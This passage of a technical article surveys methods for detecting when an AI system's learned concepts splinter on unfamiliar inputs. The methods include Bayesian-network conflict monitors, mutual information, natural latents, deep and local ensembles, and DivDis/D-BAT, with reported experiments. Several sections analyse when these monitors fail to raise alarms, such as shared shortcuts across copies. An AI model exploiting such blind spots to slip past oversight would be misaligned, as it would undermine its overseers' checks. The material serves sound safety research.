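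Jensen's measure needed an adjustment for this. If a patient's symptoms conflict with one another, conf can be positive even when the AI system's output fits them well. Onnes and colleagues therefore subtracted the conflict among the inputs. For an output o and inputs i,

IOconfl(o, i) = conf(o, i₁, …, iₙ) − conf(i₁, …, iₙ) = log [ Pr(o) / Pr(o | i) ]

where every probability comes from the normative model and takes the context into account. The result is positive exactly when the inputs make the output less likely than it was before.

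Zero is a poor threshold for raising a flag. If the inputs lower the probability of a disease from 60% to 55%, the measure is positive, though the disease remains the best diagnosis. If they raise the probability of another disease from 1% to 5%, the measure is negative, though 5% is still too low to justify diagnosing it. A follow-up paper, *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks* (2023), replaces the threshold of zero with log(r × Pr(o)), where r is the number of possible outputs. Pr(o) then cancels, and the monitor flags an output whenever the normative model's Pr(o | i) is below 1/r, the probability of choosing that output by a blind guess.

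They tested three monitors on CHILD, a network of 20 variables for diagnosing congenital heart disease from information given over the telephone, which experts at a London children's hospital helped to build. To simulate the AI system, they reduced a copy of the network to four inputs and the diagnosis. They paired each of the 40 possible combinations of the four inputs with the diagnosis this system would give, then placed each pair in six contexts, one for each combination of three age groups and the presence or absence of birth asphyxia (a lack of oxygen around birth).

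| Monitor | Flags in 240 cases |
|---|---|
| Jensen's measure, threshold 0 | 28 |
| Adjusted measure, threshold 0 | 12 |
| Adjusted measure, threshold log(r × Pr(o)) | 5 |

Only one case was flagged by all three monitors. In another, the simulated system diagnosed Fallot, a heart defect. Jensen's measure flagged this diagnosis in all six contexts, and the adjusted measure with a threshold of zero flagged it in none. With the new threshold, the monitor flagged it only for babies in the youngest age group who had suffered birth asphyxia. Onnes and colleagues wanted this kind of response because the simulated system had no information about age or asphyxia. But they had no correct answers to check against, so the experiment shows that the monitors behave differently, not which one is right. A real AI system would also differ from the normative model in ways unrelated to context, and some flags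 would come from those differences.

The normative model includes a human judgement about which differences matter, which Armstrong's definition lacked. Only variables that an expert included in the network, such as birth asphyxia, can affect the result, so the length of the Bitcoin blockchain can't. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes a related arrangement for language models, with Bayesian networks as a transparent layer between a generative model and its users.

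### When the hypotheses conflict

The colour and species rules give different labels to a white cat, even though white fur and a cat's face needn't be surprising together. To detect this conflict, a system needs to keep several hypotheses, give each a probability, and compare their predictions.

A standard score for the comparison is the *mutual information* between the hypothesis and the prediction. It measures how much you would expect to learn about the label if someone told you which hypothesis was correct. For a label y, an input x and a hypothesis h,

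I(y; h | x) = H(y | x) − Σ Pr(h) H(y | x, h)

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty of the combined prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty that would remain under each hypothesis separately.

Suppose "label follows colour" and "label follows texture" each have a probability of 0.5. For a red, furred object, the colour rule predicts "rube" and the texture rule predicts "blegg", each with certainty. The combined prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each rule's own prediction has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between the label and the rule is therefore 1 bit. It is 0 for any training object, because the rules agree on those.

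Now suppose the object is wrapped in paper. The combined prediction is again 50–50, but this time it is because each rule on its own can only predict 50–50.

| Object | Colour rule: chance of rube | Texture rule: chance of rube | Combined entropy | Average entropy per rule | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrapped in paper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

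Combined entropy alone can't distinguish the last two rows. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used mutual information to decide which examples were worth paying someone to label. They noted that methods based only on total uncertainty can keep selecting noisy examples, whose labels teach the system little. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) identifies this mutual information score with the "expected information gain" that the statistician Dennis Lindley described in 1956, and with a method called query by committee.

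Mutual information and conf can each be zero when the other is not. Suppose the sorter moves to a factory where colour and texture are independent, and its network learns this. Red and furred now have a joint probability of 0.25, so conf is 0. But nobody has specified which feature the label should follow, so the mutual information for a red, furred object is still 1 bit. Conversely, a sorter that has settled on the colour rule has a mutual information of 0 on every object, even one whose features produce a conf of +5.6. The first case matters more for splintering, because an AI that has learned the statistics of its new environment will not classify the objects there as unusual.

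The score depends on the probability of each hypothesis. If the colour rule has a probability of 0.99 and the texture rule 0.01, the mutual information on a red, furred object is only 0.08 bits, even though the rules' predictions conflict as sharply as before. A system whose learning process strongly favours the wrong rule may therefore give only a weak signal.

Mutual information also isn't a general measure of ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists it as a defect that the score isn't highest when a learner knows nothing. For example, a learner that considers every probability of "rube" between 0 and 1 equally likely scores about 0.28 bits, while two confident rules that disagree produce a score of 1 bit. That ordering seems about right for detecting splintering, because the aim is to find clashes between two definite readings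 of a label.

### What raises no alarm

Neither score can detect anything the model leaves out. Suppose an ordinary-looking rube contains vanadium, and the factory's network has no variable for metal. The network receives only "red" and "smooth", so conf is −1, just as for a perfect rube. The colour and texture rules both classify it as a rube, so the mutual information is 0. Neither score reflects the metal, which is the only fact that matters if the factory wanted palladium.

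Jensen and colleagues described the same limit with a system that analyses blood samples from pregnant women and contains only diseases relevant to them. A sample from a man is outside the model. If his results conflict, the network could raise an alarm, but it couldn't distinguish his case from a laboratory error. His results might also look like those of a pregnant woman with a disease the model includes, and then the network would raise no alarm.

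MUNIN's builders had tried to allow for the unexpected by adding "other" variables and "other" states. In Holmes's network, such a variable could cover lightning or a baseball through the window. But it is hard to assign probabilities to an unknown cause, so they entered conflicting data and adjusted the numbers until "other" responded as they wanted. The extra states could also make the calculations much larger. From a result of "other", the user learns only that the known causes fit badly, not what concept is missing.

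An agent might avoid missing variables by including every possible hypothesis from the start, as AIXI does. AIXI is an idealised agent that no real computer could run. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights as observations arrive. If its world looks classical until it observes quantum effects, programs that imitate classical physics lose weight and programs that imitate quantum physics gain it. Armstrong pointed out that AIXI doesn't flag this change, because it shifts weight between programs after every observation, including when it learns that a coin is slightly biased.

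Adding a mutual-information score wouldn't solve this. AIXI's programs make different predictions about the next observation whenever there is anything left to learn, so the score would rise for the biased coin too. The agent doesn't link "energy" in one program to "energy" in another, so it has no record that a concept has changed its meaning. Armstrong accepted that such a change can always be described in Bayesian terms once the new feature is known. He thought this misleading, because the hard part is noticing the missing feature and deciding what to do about it.

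"Knows what it knows" learning, introduced in 2008, treats disagreement more strictly. The learner must either make an accurate prediction or answer "I don't know", and it may give that answer only a limited number of times. With a finite list of rules that each give a definite label, it can predict only when all the rules that still fit the data agree. After each "I don't know" it sees the right answer, which eliminates at least one rule, so a list of *n* rules allows at most *n* − 1 such answers. The colour and texture rules would lead to an "I don't know" on the first object with mixed features. The learner doesn't weight the rules, so a rule with too little weight to affect mutual information much can still prevent a prediction.

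The guarantee holds only if the correct rule is on the list. A sorter with only those two rules would confidently misclassify the vanadium rube. A list of every rule that fits the data would include the strange ones that follow colour until noon and reverse afterwards. Those disagree with the sensible rules about almost everything, so the learner would keep outputting "I don't know". Armstrong grouped this method with AIXI as an attempt to approximate an ideal set of hypotheses.

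### Comparison with deep networks

Conflict is harder to see in a deep network than in a Bayesian one. The factory's Bayesian network has a variable called "texture", so the monitor can trace a conflict to it. A deep network trained on photographs has no such variable. If it represents texture, it does so through the joint activity of many units that also help to represent other things. Jensen's formula also needs Pr(red) and Pr(furred), but an image classifier normally provides only the probability of each label. The clarity of Bayesian networks is why researchers also use them to represent a human's model and a machine's model in a puzzle about whether a diamond is still in its vault.

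This clarity requires someone to turn a photograph into findings such as "red" and "furred" before the calculation can start. Experts supplied the variables for CHILD, and the telephone reports came in a form that matched them. Deep networks became popular largely because they find useful features in raw data without this help. A fair comparison has to include the work people did to prepare the Bayesian network's variables and inputs.

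Deep networks also usually lack an explicit posterior, meaning a probability for each hypothesis after training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) stresses that mutual information is a Bayesian quantity, because it treats the model's parameters as uncertain. Ordinary training returns a single set of weights, which amounts to one hypothesis with a probability of 1, so the mutual information is 0 on every input, including the white cat. The network's output may still be uncertain, but it doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from noise or from rival rules.

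Engineers can approximate the missing posterior by training several networks and treating them as samples from it, but a small sample distorts the score. Suppose five networks are each certain of their answer. If they don't all agree, the smallest possible disagreement is four against one, which scores 0.72 bits. A score between zero and 0.72 is possible only if at least one network is uncertain, and the formula counts that uncertainty as noise. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) works out which combinations of noise and disagreement a given number of networks can produce. In its experiments, the share of uncertainty that the formula attributed to disagreement fell as the networks grew, reaching about 20% for the largest, and rose again when more networks were added. The noise term was often better than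 the disagreement term at spotting classes absent from training, which the disagreement term is meant to detect. The clean separation of noise and disagreement in the rube example therefore relies on having the actual hypotheses and their weights, which large networks don't provide.

The two kinds of model also differ in how they gain features. If the factory discovers that its objects contain metal, someone can add a "metal" variable to the Bayesian network, connect it to "kind", and leave the colour and texture variables unchanged. This change is visible, so it can prompt a monitor to check whether an old reward has splintered. An ordinary deep network keeps the same units when it learns about metal, so any new concept has to appear as a new pattern in their activity, with no visible change to prompt a check.

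Holtman's comment on Armstrong's original post qualifies this contrast. Systems that build a causal graph as they go are natural examples of a changing feature set, but one can describe any system as having fixed features by treating every change as a change in probabilities. For example, a Bayesian network could have had an unconnected "metal" variable all along. Conversely, one could say that a deep network gains a feature when its units start to respond to metal, even though its design has not changed. The practical difference is that a new concept usually changes a Bayesian network's graph, where a monitor can detect it, whereas in a deep network somebody has to look for it.

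### When hidden variables must translate

A deep network with no variable named "rube" might still contain something that plays the same role. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when it must. A *latent* is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, such as "kind" in the factory's network. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

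They assume that both latents satisfy *mediation*, which means that once you know the latent, X₁ gives you no further information about X₂. Alice can then have her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that you can determine its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Their standard example is temperature. You can estimate the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any sizeable part of the gas, and two well-separated parts have little else in common.

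Bob's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's latent can be worked out from either observable, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's latent must determine it. Redundancy is also necessary for this result. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which satisfies mediation because X₂ can't add any information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He could equally use X₂. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each observable determines it.

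The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and noting which side comes up more often in each. The majority is nearly always the same in both batches, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

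In the factory's network, "kind" is an approximate natural latent for colour and texture. Colour and texture are independent once you know the kind, and either feature alone leaves about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the kind. If another model makes the same predictions and its latent satisfies mediation, then by the theorem that latent leaves at most about 0.09 bits of uncertainty about "kind".

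But that figure is an average over all objects, and only 1% of them have mixed features. Bob's latent could be colour, which satisfies mediation and matches Alice's "kind" 99.5% of the time. It would still classify every red, furred object as a rube, where Alice's network gives 50–50 odds. So the theorem allows the same rule that causes trouble with the white cat, and translation can be almost perfect on average yet fail on the inputs where hypotheses conflict.

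The problem gets worse if mixed objects become common. When colour and texture are completely independent, no informative variable can be worked out from colour alone and also from texture alone. The only natural latent left is a constant, so "kind" no longer has the guarantee that comes with being a natural latent. This describes how a concept splinters, and it could in principle serve as a warning.

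A trained network may not meet the theorem's conditions. Natural latents don't exist for every set of observations, and a network needn't make the same predictions as the person trying to understand it. Even small differences in predictions can matter a great deal, which Wentworth and Lorell call the "tiny mixtures" problem in *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, though they note that the two agents could settle such differences by experiment. The theory also has a gap. Wentworth and Lorell had believed that whenever a looser, partly random kind of natural latent exists, an approximately deterministic one does too, but according to a correction in the online version of *Natural Latents*, the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open.

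In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth hopes that natural latents can connect a network's internal concepts with a person's. But even where the theorem applies, it proves only that a translation exists. It doesn't locate the latent among a network's billions of weights or provide the function that translates it, and people would still have to work out which of their words refers to it.

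## Ensembles of ordinary networks: when copies fail to disagree

The simplest way to get rival hypotheses from a deep network is to train several copies of it. An *ensemble* is a set of models trained on the same data whose predictions can be compared or combined. In a *deep ensemble*, a method introduced in 2017, the copies usually have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the training examples. To use the ensemble as a detector, you show a new input to every copy and flag it if their answers differ enough. If half the copies had learned to sort cats and dogs by colour and the other half by species, the two halves would disagree about a white cat.

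That only works if the copies learn different rules, and nothing in the method makes them do so.

### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Researchers often credit it for networks doing well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that this bias can be extreme. In their example of telling white swans from bears, colour is easy to learn and works for everything except polar bears, while shape is harder to learn but almost always right.

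One measure of a feature's simplicity is how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs if it uses that feature alone. If one class has high values and the other has low values, one cut is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, it takes four. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on their answers, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of these designs reached 95.4% accuracy with the photographs alone, so the photographs weren't too hard to learn from.

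Shah and colleagues then tested ensembles on two synthetic datasets. In the first, all features were equally simple. Different copies relied on different features, each copy scored about 75% on test data, and ensembles of five and ten copies improved on that by roughly 15% and 20%. The second dataset had harder features that were perfectly reliable and one easy feature that was uninformative for half the examples, so no rule based on the easy feature alone could beat 75%. Every copy used the easy feature and got the same examples wrong, so ensembles of three, five and ten copies all stayed at 75%.

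Copies tend to disagree when the rival features are about equally easy to learn, and to agree when one is much easier. If fur colour is much easier to learn than species, every copy will classify the white cat as a dog with high confidence, and the detector won't flag it. Retraining from a new random start samples again from the rules that training tends to find, which may be a small fraction of the rules that fit the data.

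A shared mistake can also look like noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble to fit a curve that wiggles rapidly on the left and is smooth on the right, with almost no noise in the data on the left. All the copies missed the wiggles in much the same way, so they disagreed very little on the left. Each copy also estimated how noisy the data were, and these estimates counted the error as noise. The ensemble therefore reported high noise and low model uncertainty in a region where noise was low and model uncertainty should have been high.

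### The Delft study

If the danger depends on how easy the wrong feature is to learn, changing how easy it is should change the danger. Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, varied this using black silhouettes of handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. Each of the ten digits had its own set of *N* photographs, which never appeared behind any other digit in training. A network could therefore learn to read the digit or memorise which photographs went with which label. Memorising meant learning ten photographs when *N* = 1 and 640 when *N* = 64.

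At test time, Hidayat reassigned the sets of photographs to different digits, so the familiar backgrounds now indicated the wrong label. He then counted how often the prediction matched the background's old label, which he called the background-follow rate. This measures reliance on the background more directly than accuracy does, because a network can also misread a digit for reasons unrelated to the background.

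For small *N*, the follow rate was close to 100%, and ensembling didn't help. At *N* = 4, going from one copy of a small network to eight raised accuracy only from 37.5% to 42.1%. At *N* = 8, the same change raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4% and lowered the follow rate from 26.9% to 16.3%. For *N* = 32 and above, a single copy scored above 91%, so ensembling could add little.

At *N* = 8, the ensemble's accuracy and follow rate add up to more than 100%, so some test images must have kept a background that matched their digit. A network that ignored backgrounds would therefore still have had a follow rate above zero. Hidayat computed the rate from the averaged prediction, so a drop could mean either that each copy relied less on the background or that the copies' errors caused by the background cancelled out. The second seems more likely because the copies all had the same training.

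The thesis tested accuracy but did not test whether disagreement would work as an alarm. Averaging helps when copies make different mistakes, and copies that make different mistakes disagree. So an alarm would probably have worked best around *N* = 8 and worst at *N* = 1 or 2, where nearly every answer was wrong and nearly every copy made the same mistake.

Larger networks also kept relying on the background for longer, presumably because they could memorise more photographs. At *N* = 8, where the small network scored 71.3%, two networks with about three and six times as many parameters scored 13.0% and 26.6%. Switching from squared error to cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, lowered the small network's score at *N* = 8 by 33 points. These results come from one artificial dataset with a perfect link between background and label, and Hidayat excluded some runs of the larger networks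 that had failed to train properly.

### A missing cue and a misleading one

Networks that have learned a shortcut sometimes disagree strongly. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) sorted the digits 1 to 9 into three classes and coloured the images by class. They trained ensembles of three networks on these images, then tested them on uncoloured zeros, which belong to none of the classes. When colour was strongly linked to class in training, each network was nearly certain of its answer, and the networks disagreed almost as much as possible. Networks trained on uncoloured digits were less certain and disagreed mildly.

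The test inputs differed from those Shah and colleagues used, which may explain why the results look opposite. The zeros had no colour cue, so a rule based on colour could not settle the answer, and each copy's answer probably depended on accidents of its training. A white cat does have a colour, which every colour-based copy has learned to classify as "dog". So an ensemble may detect that its shortcut is missing but fail to detect that it is misleading. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that the copies may not disagree if they all adopt the same shortcut. In one of their experiments, where the cue was a single coloured pixel, the copies began to agree again as training went on.

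### What disagreement adds to doubt

Before any of this, many researchers thought that disagreement was at least a good sign of unfamiliar data. The copies have all fitted the training data, so they should agree there and drift apart elsewhere. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this idea at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as

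U = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability given to class *i*. The uncertainty of an ensemble's averaged prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

ensemble uncertainty = variance between copies + average uncertainty of each copy

The variance serves the same purpose here as mutual information did for the colour and texture rules. It is high when confident copies disagree and zero when they all give the same 50–50 answer. The two parts needn't rise together, so the variance might provide information that the other part doesn't.

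Abe and colleagues trained five copies of each of ten network designs on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and five copies of each of three designs on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They compared the copies' variance on ordinary test images with their variance on several kinds of unfamiliar images. CIFAR10.1 and ImageNetV2 contain new photographs gathered in the same way as the originals. CINIC10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR10, but its pictures come from ImageNet. CIFAR10C and ImageNetC add distortions such as blur and fog.

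The variance was higher on unfamiliar images, as expected, but the difference almost disappeared among images on which the individual copies were equally confident. The remaining difference was at most a few percentage points, or not statistically significant. For example, if each copy is about 70% confident in its answer, the copies differ from one another about as much on a familiar photograph as on an unfamiliar one. The extra disagreement on unfamiliar data came from the copies being less confident, which you could have learned from one copy. In a model simple enough for exact Bayesian inference, that method did give higher variance on unfamiliar data even after the same adjustment, so the problem lies in using ensembles as a substitute for exact inference.

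This is evidence against using ensembles as novelty detectors, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can detect conflicts between learned rules, because blurred frogs and new photographs of trucks don't create such conflicts. The sign of a conflict would be copies that are individually confident but disagree, as Wimmer and colleagues saw with their uncoloured zeros. Abe and colleagues showed that this combination is no more common on ordinary kinds of unfamiliar data than on familiar data. It could still occur sometimes, and be informative when it does.

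### Larger networks and language models

Disagreement between copies also tends to shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that wider networks trained on handwritten digits disagreed less about both familiar and unfamiliar images, although their accuracy barely changed. He suggests that a wide network may act like a group of smaller networks, with many internal parts whose differences average out before they reach the output. If you split 24 networks into two groups of twelve and average each group's outputs, the two averages will be much closer together than the outputs of two single networks. As evidence, he extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one and recovered most of the disagreement of a real ensemble. He acknowledges that other explanations could fit. Less disagreement doesn't always make a detector worse, since his wider digit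 networks were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing.

For language models, the most detailed evidence comes from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026). The paper divides the error that a perfect next-word predictor would avoid into a visible part and an invisible part. The visible part is the error that pooling the copies' predictions removes, and it depends on how much the copies disagree. The invisible part is the error that remains after pooling, including every mistake the copies share, and comparing the copies cannot reveal it.

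Both parts of the error shrank as models grew, but the invisible part shrank faster. In one family of models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%. Disagreement therefore captures a larger share of the remaining error as models grow, which is more encouraging than Kirsch's result on its own. In the larger models, disagreement also indicated where the error lay better than a single model's uncertainty did. The exact shares depend on an estimate of how well a perfect predictor could do, which nobody knows precisely. They are also averages over ordinary text, so a rare input on which every copy follows the same wrong rule would hardly affect them.

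Engineers usually make several versions of a large language model by adapting one pretrained model rather than training each from scratch, and this removes much of the disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that copies that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement that independent copies would have. Copies made with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, had two to four times less disagreement than fully trained copies that branched off at the same late point. Ensembles of image networks designed to save compute can have the same problem. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested a method whose members share most of their weights and found almost no disagreement between them, while a full deep ensemble was best at separating familiar from unfamiliar images.

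Combining models from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

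However, a detector needs only one model to disagree, not a correct majority. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so some model gave the correct answer in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong. An alarm triggered by any disagreement would have caught those cases, but it would also have gone off whenever one weak model disagreed with a correct majority. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reduces that problem by comparing a few models of similar size. It reports that their disagreement reliably exposes confident wrong answers, although disagreement can't expose wrong answers that all the models share.

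### Local ensembles

Training many copies takes a lot of compute, and someone who has only a finished network may not be able to do it at all. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) proposed a four-step method that looks for the other hypotheses very close to a single trained network.

1. Take the trained network and consider small changes to its weights. Some directions of change quickly raise the training loss, while others hardly affect it.
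2. Find the *m* steepest directions. These are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. All the remaining directions count as flat, and moving along them gives slightly different networks that fit the training data about equally well.
3. For a new input *x*, calculate the gradient *g*(*x*), which shows how the prediction would change with each weight.
4. Remove the part of *g*(*x*) that lies along the steep directions. The length of what is left is the score.

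If the columns of U are the *m* steep directions, the score is ‖(I − UUᵀ) *g*(*x*)‖. The score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction under small random steps along the flat directions.

For example, suppose a model tells rubes from bleggs by predicting *w*₁ × colour + *w*₂ × texture, where red and smooth count as +1 and blue and furred as −1. In training, colour and texture always match, so the loss depends only on *w*₁ + *w*₂. The steep direction raises both weights equally, and the flat direction raises one while lowering the other by the same amount. For an ordinary rube, the prediction's gradient is (1, 1), which lies entirely along the steep direction, so the score is 0. For a red, furred object, the gradient is (1, −1), which lies entirely along the flat direction, so the score is √2, or about 1.41.

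In this example, the score does not depend on the weights the model has learned. A model that uses only colour, with *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0, would still get a score of 1.41 on the red, furred object. An ensemble would need at least one copy that had learned to use texture, but the local method only needs it to be possible to shift weight from colour to texture without worsening the fit.

Madras and colleagues compared their score with the actual disagreement among 20 trained networks on four small datasets and found an imperfect match, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.87. They then added artificial features to the data, each a fixed combination of two existing ones, and broke that relationship in some test examples while keeping each feature's own values ordinary. Their score identified these examples better than three methods based on distance from familiar data.

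In a harder test, networks were trained on photographs of celebrities to predict one attribute, such as whether the person was male, that always matched another in the training images, such as wearing eyeglasses. The networks misclassified 1% to 6% of test images in which the two attributes matched and 90% to 98% of those in which they didn't, so they had almost completely learned the wrong attribute. The table shows how well different scores picked out the mismatched images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Local ensembles have two versions, one based on the gradient of the prediction and one on the gradient of the loss.

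| Label and matching attribute | Network's own uncertainty | Best distance method | Local, loss version | Local, prediction version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, eyeglasses | 0.738 | 0.589 | 0.770 | 0.364 |
| Male, hat | 0.677 | 0.578 | 0.684 | 0.544 |
| Attractive, eyeglasses | 0.461 | 0.521 | 0.454 | 0.519 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.433 | 0.547 | 0.456 | 0.582 |

The loss version did best when the label was "male", but only slightly better than the network's own uncertainty. For "attractive" it was worse than guessing, and the prediction version was a little better. Someone who didn't already know which images were in conflict couldn't tell which version to trust.

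The number of steep directions, *m*, is also hard to choose. If it is too small, the score includes changes that the training data rule out, and if it is too large, the score misses changes that the data allow. Memory also limits *m*, because each direction contains one number for every weight in the network. The celebrity test used 3,000 directions. For a network with a billion weights, storing that many would take about 12 terabytes at the standard four bytes per number.

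The most serious limit comes from staying close to one network. Madras and colleagues say their method can't replace a full ensemble, whose members may settle in separate regions of weight space. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their language models, where copies that separated late in training disagreed much less than independent ones. If sorting by species requires very different weights from sorting by colour, no small step from a colour-based network will produce a species-based one, and a white cat may get a low score.

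## Cows on sand: training a network to hold rival hypotheses

Training more copies of a network doesn't help much when simplicity bias leads them all to the same easy rule. Developers can instead change the training so that the copies have to differ. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. The rules "go by the animal" and "go by the background" both fit all of these photographs. If the developers also have unlabelled photographs, a few of which show cows on sand, they can penalise two classifiers for giving the same answers on the unlabelled set. The classifiers can lower the penalty if one uses the animal and the other the background.

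Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) turned this idea into a method called DivDis in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. At about the same time, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method, D-BAT, in *Agree to Disagree*. The two methods penalise agreement differently, and each fails on data that suit the other.

### Near-optimal functions

Lee and colleagues begin with the set of all functions that do well enough on the training distribution:

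F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }

F contains every function the network could represent, L(f) is the average loss of f on data from the same source as the training set, and ε is a small tolerance. Both the animal rule and the background rule belong to this *near-optimal set*. If the training photographs contain no tractors, the set also includes some strange rules, such as "go by the animal unless there is a tractor in the picture". As with any underspecified problem, ordinary testing can't distinguish between these rules.

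The set is usually infinite, so Lee and colleagues group its members into equivalence classes using an unlabelled dataset D from the new setting. Two functions f and g are equivalent if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. For example, a rule based on horns and a rule based on hooves are equivalent if they agree on all of D. The animal and background rules are equivalent if D includes only cows on grass and camels on sand, but adding one cow on sand puts them in separate classes. With two labels and *n* unlabelled photographs, there are at most 2ⁿ classes. Ten photographs allow up to 1,024, so DivDis trains only a few functions and tries to make them as different as possible.

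The approach therefore depends on data in which the features don't occur together. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related limit for methods that learn from several environments. If the misleading feature doesn't behave detectably differently across those environments, the right feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. Unlabelled data from the new setting also matters for ACE, an algorithm that *CoinRun* (2023) tested on a game-playing agent.

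### DivDis step by step

1. Build one network with several *heads*, which are separate output layers on top of shared layers. Each head gives its own label, so each can express a different hypothesis. Most of the experiments used two.
2. Train every head on the labelled photographs with cross-entropy, so that each learns to label cows on grass "cow" and camels on sand "camel".
3. At the same time, run the unlabelled photographs through the network and penalise the mutual information between the heads' answers.
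4. Add a regulariser that keeps each head's overall share of "cow" answers close to an expected share, such as the share in the training data. Without it, a head could fit the labelled photographs and call every unlabelled one a cow. Its answers would then reveal nothing about the other head's, and the penalty would be zero.
5. Rank the unlabelled photographs by how far apart the heads' predictions are, have a person label the top few, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

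The training loss is the sum of the cross-entropy terms, λ₁ times the mutual information, and λ₂ times the regulariser. The developers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

In the Bayesian network, high mutual information indicated a conflict about one object. Here it measures how well you can predict one head's answers from the other's across many photographs.

A single label can be enough for the last step. If the animal head labels a cow on sand "cow" and the background head labels it "camel", the true label eliminates one of them. Lee and colleagues also derived a bound for labels chosen at random. To pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

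m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads, a gap of 0.5 and 95% confidence, that comes to 36 labels. In one of their experiments, a single label chosen by disagreement was enough, while random selection worked with 32.

Asking for labels on the inputs that a single network is uncertain about can fail completely. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) simulated a classifier trained on data in which a misleading feature nearly always matched the right one. The classifier was confidently wrong about a large region of unusual cases, so a search for uncertain points skipped that region and returned points that the classifier already labelled correctly. A classifier that relies on the background would be just as confident that a cow on sand is a camel, so flagging that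 photograph for labelling takes a second head that disagrees with the first.

A person can sometimes choose between heads without any new labels. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. Even when two heads gave the same label to a training image, the highlighted regions showed that the heads used different parts of it.

### When opposite answers come from the same feature

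Simply rewarding the heads for disagreeing wouldn't ensure that they use different features, as Lee and colleagues point out. Two heads could give opposite answers on every unlabelled photograph even though both depend only on the background. For instance, one head could treat grass as a sign of a cow everywhere, while the other does so only in the labelled photographs and reverses the rule in the unlabelled ones. The second head would need some way to tell the two sets apart, but a difference in camera might be enough.

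The mutual information penalty discourages this. If each head labels half of the photographs "cow", two heads that always disagree share 1 bit of information, the same as two identical heads, because either head's output determines the other's. The penalty falls to zero only when the outputs are statistically independent, which here means that the heads agree on exactly half of the photographs.

D-BAT rewards disagreement directly. It trains one network in the ordinary way and then trains a separate one to fit the labelled data while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues had tried training both at once but found it unstable. For each unlabelled photograph, the agreement loss is

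A = −log [ p₁(cow) p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) p₂(cow) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. If both give "cow" a probability of 0.9, the sum in brackets is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. If one of them switches to 0.9 for "camel", the sum rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20.

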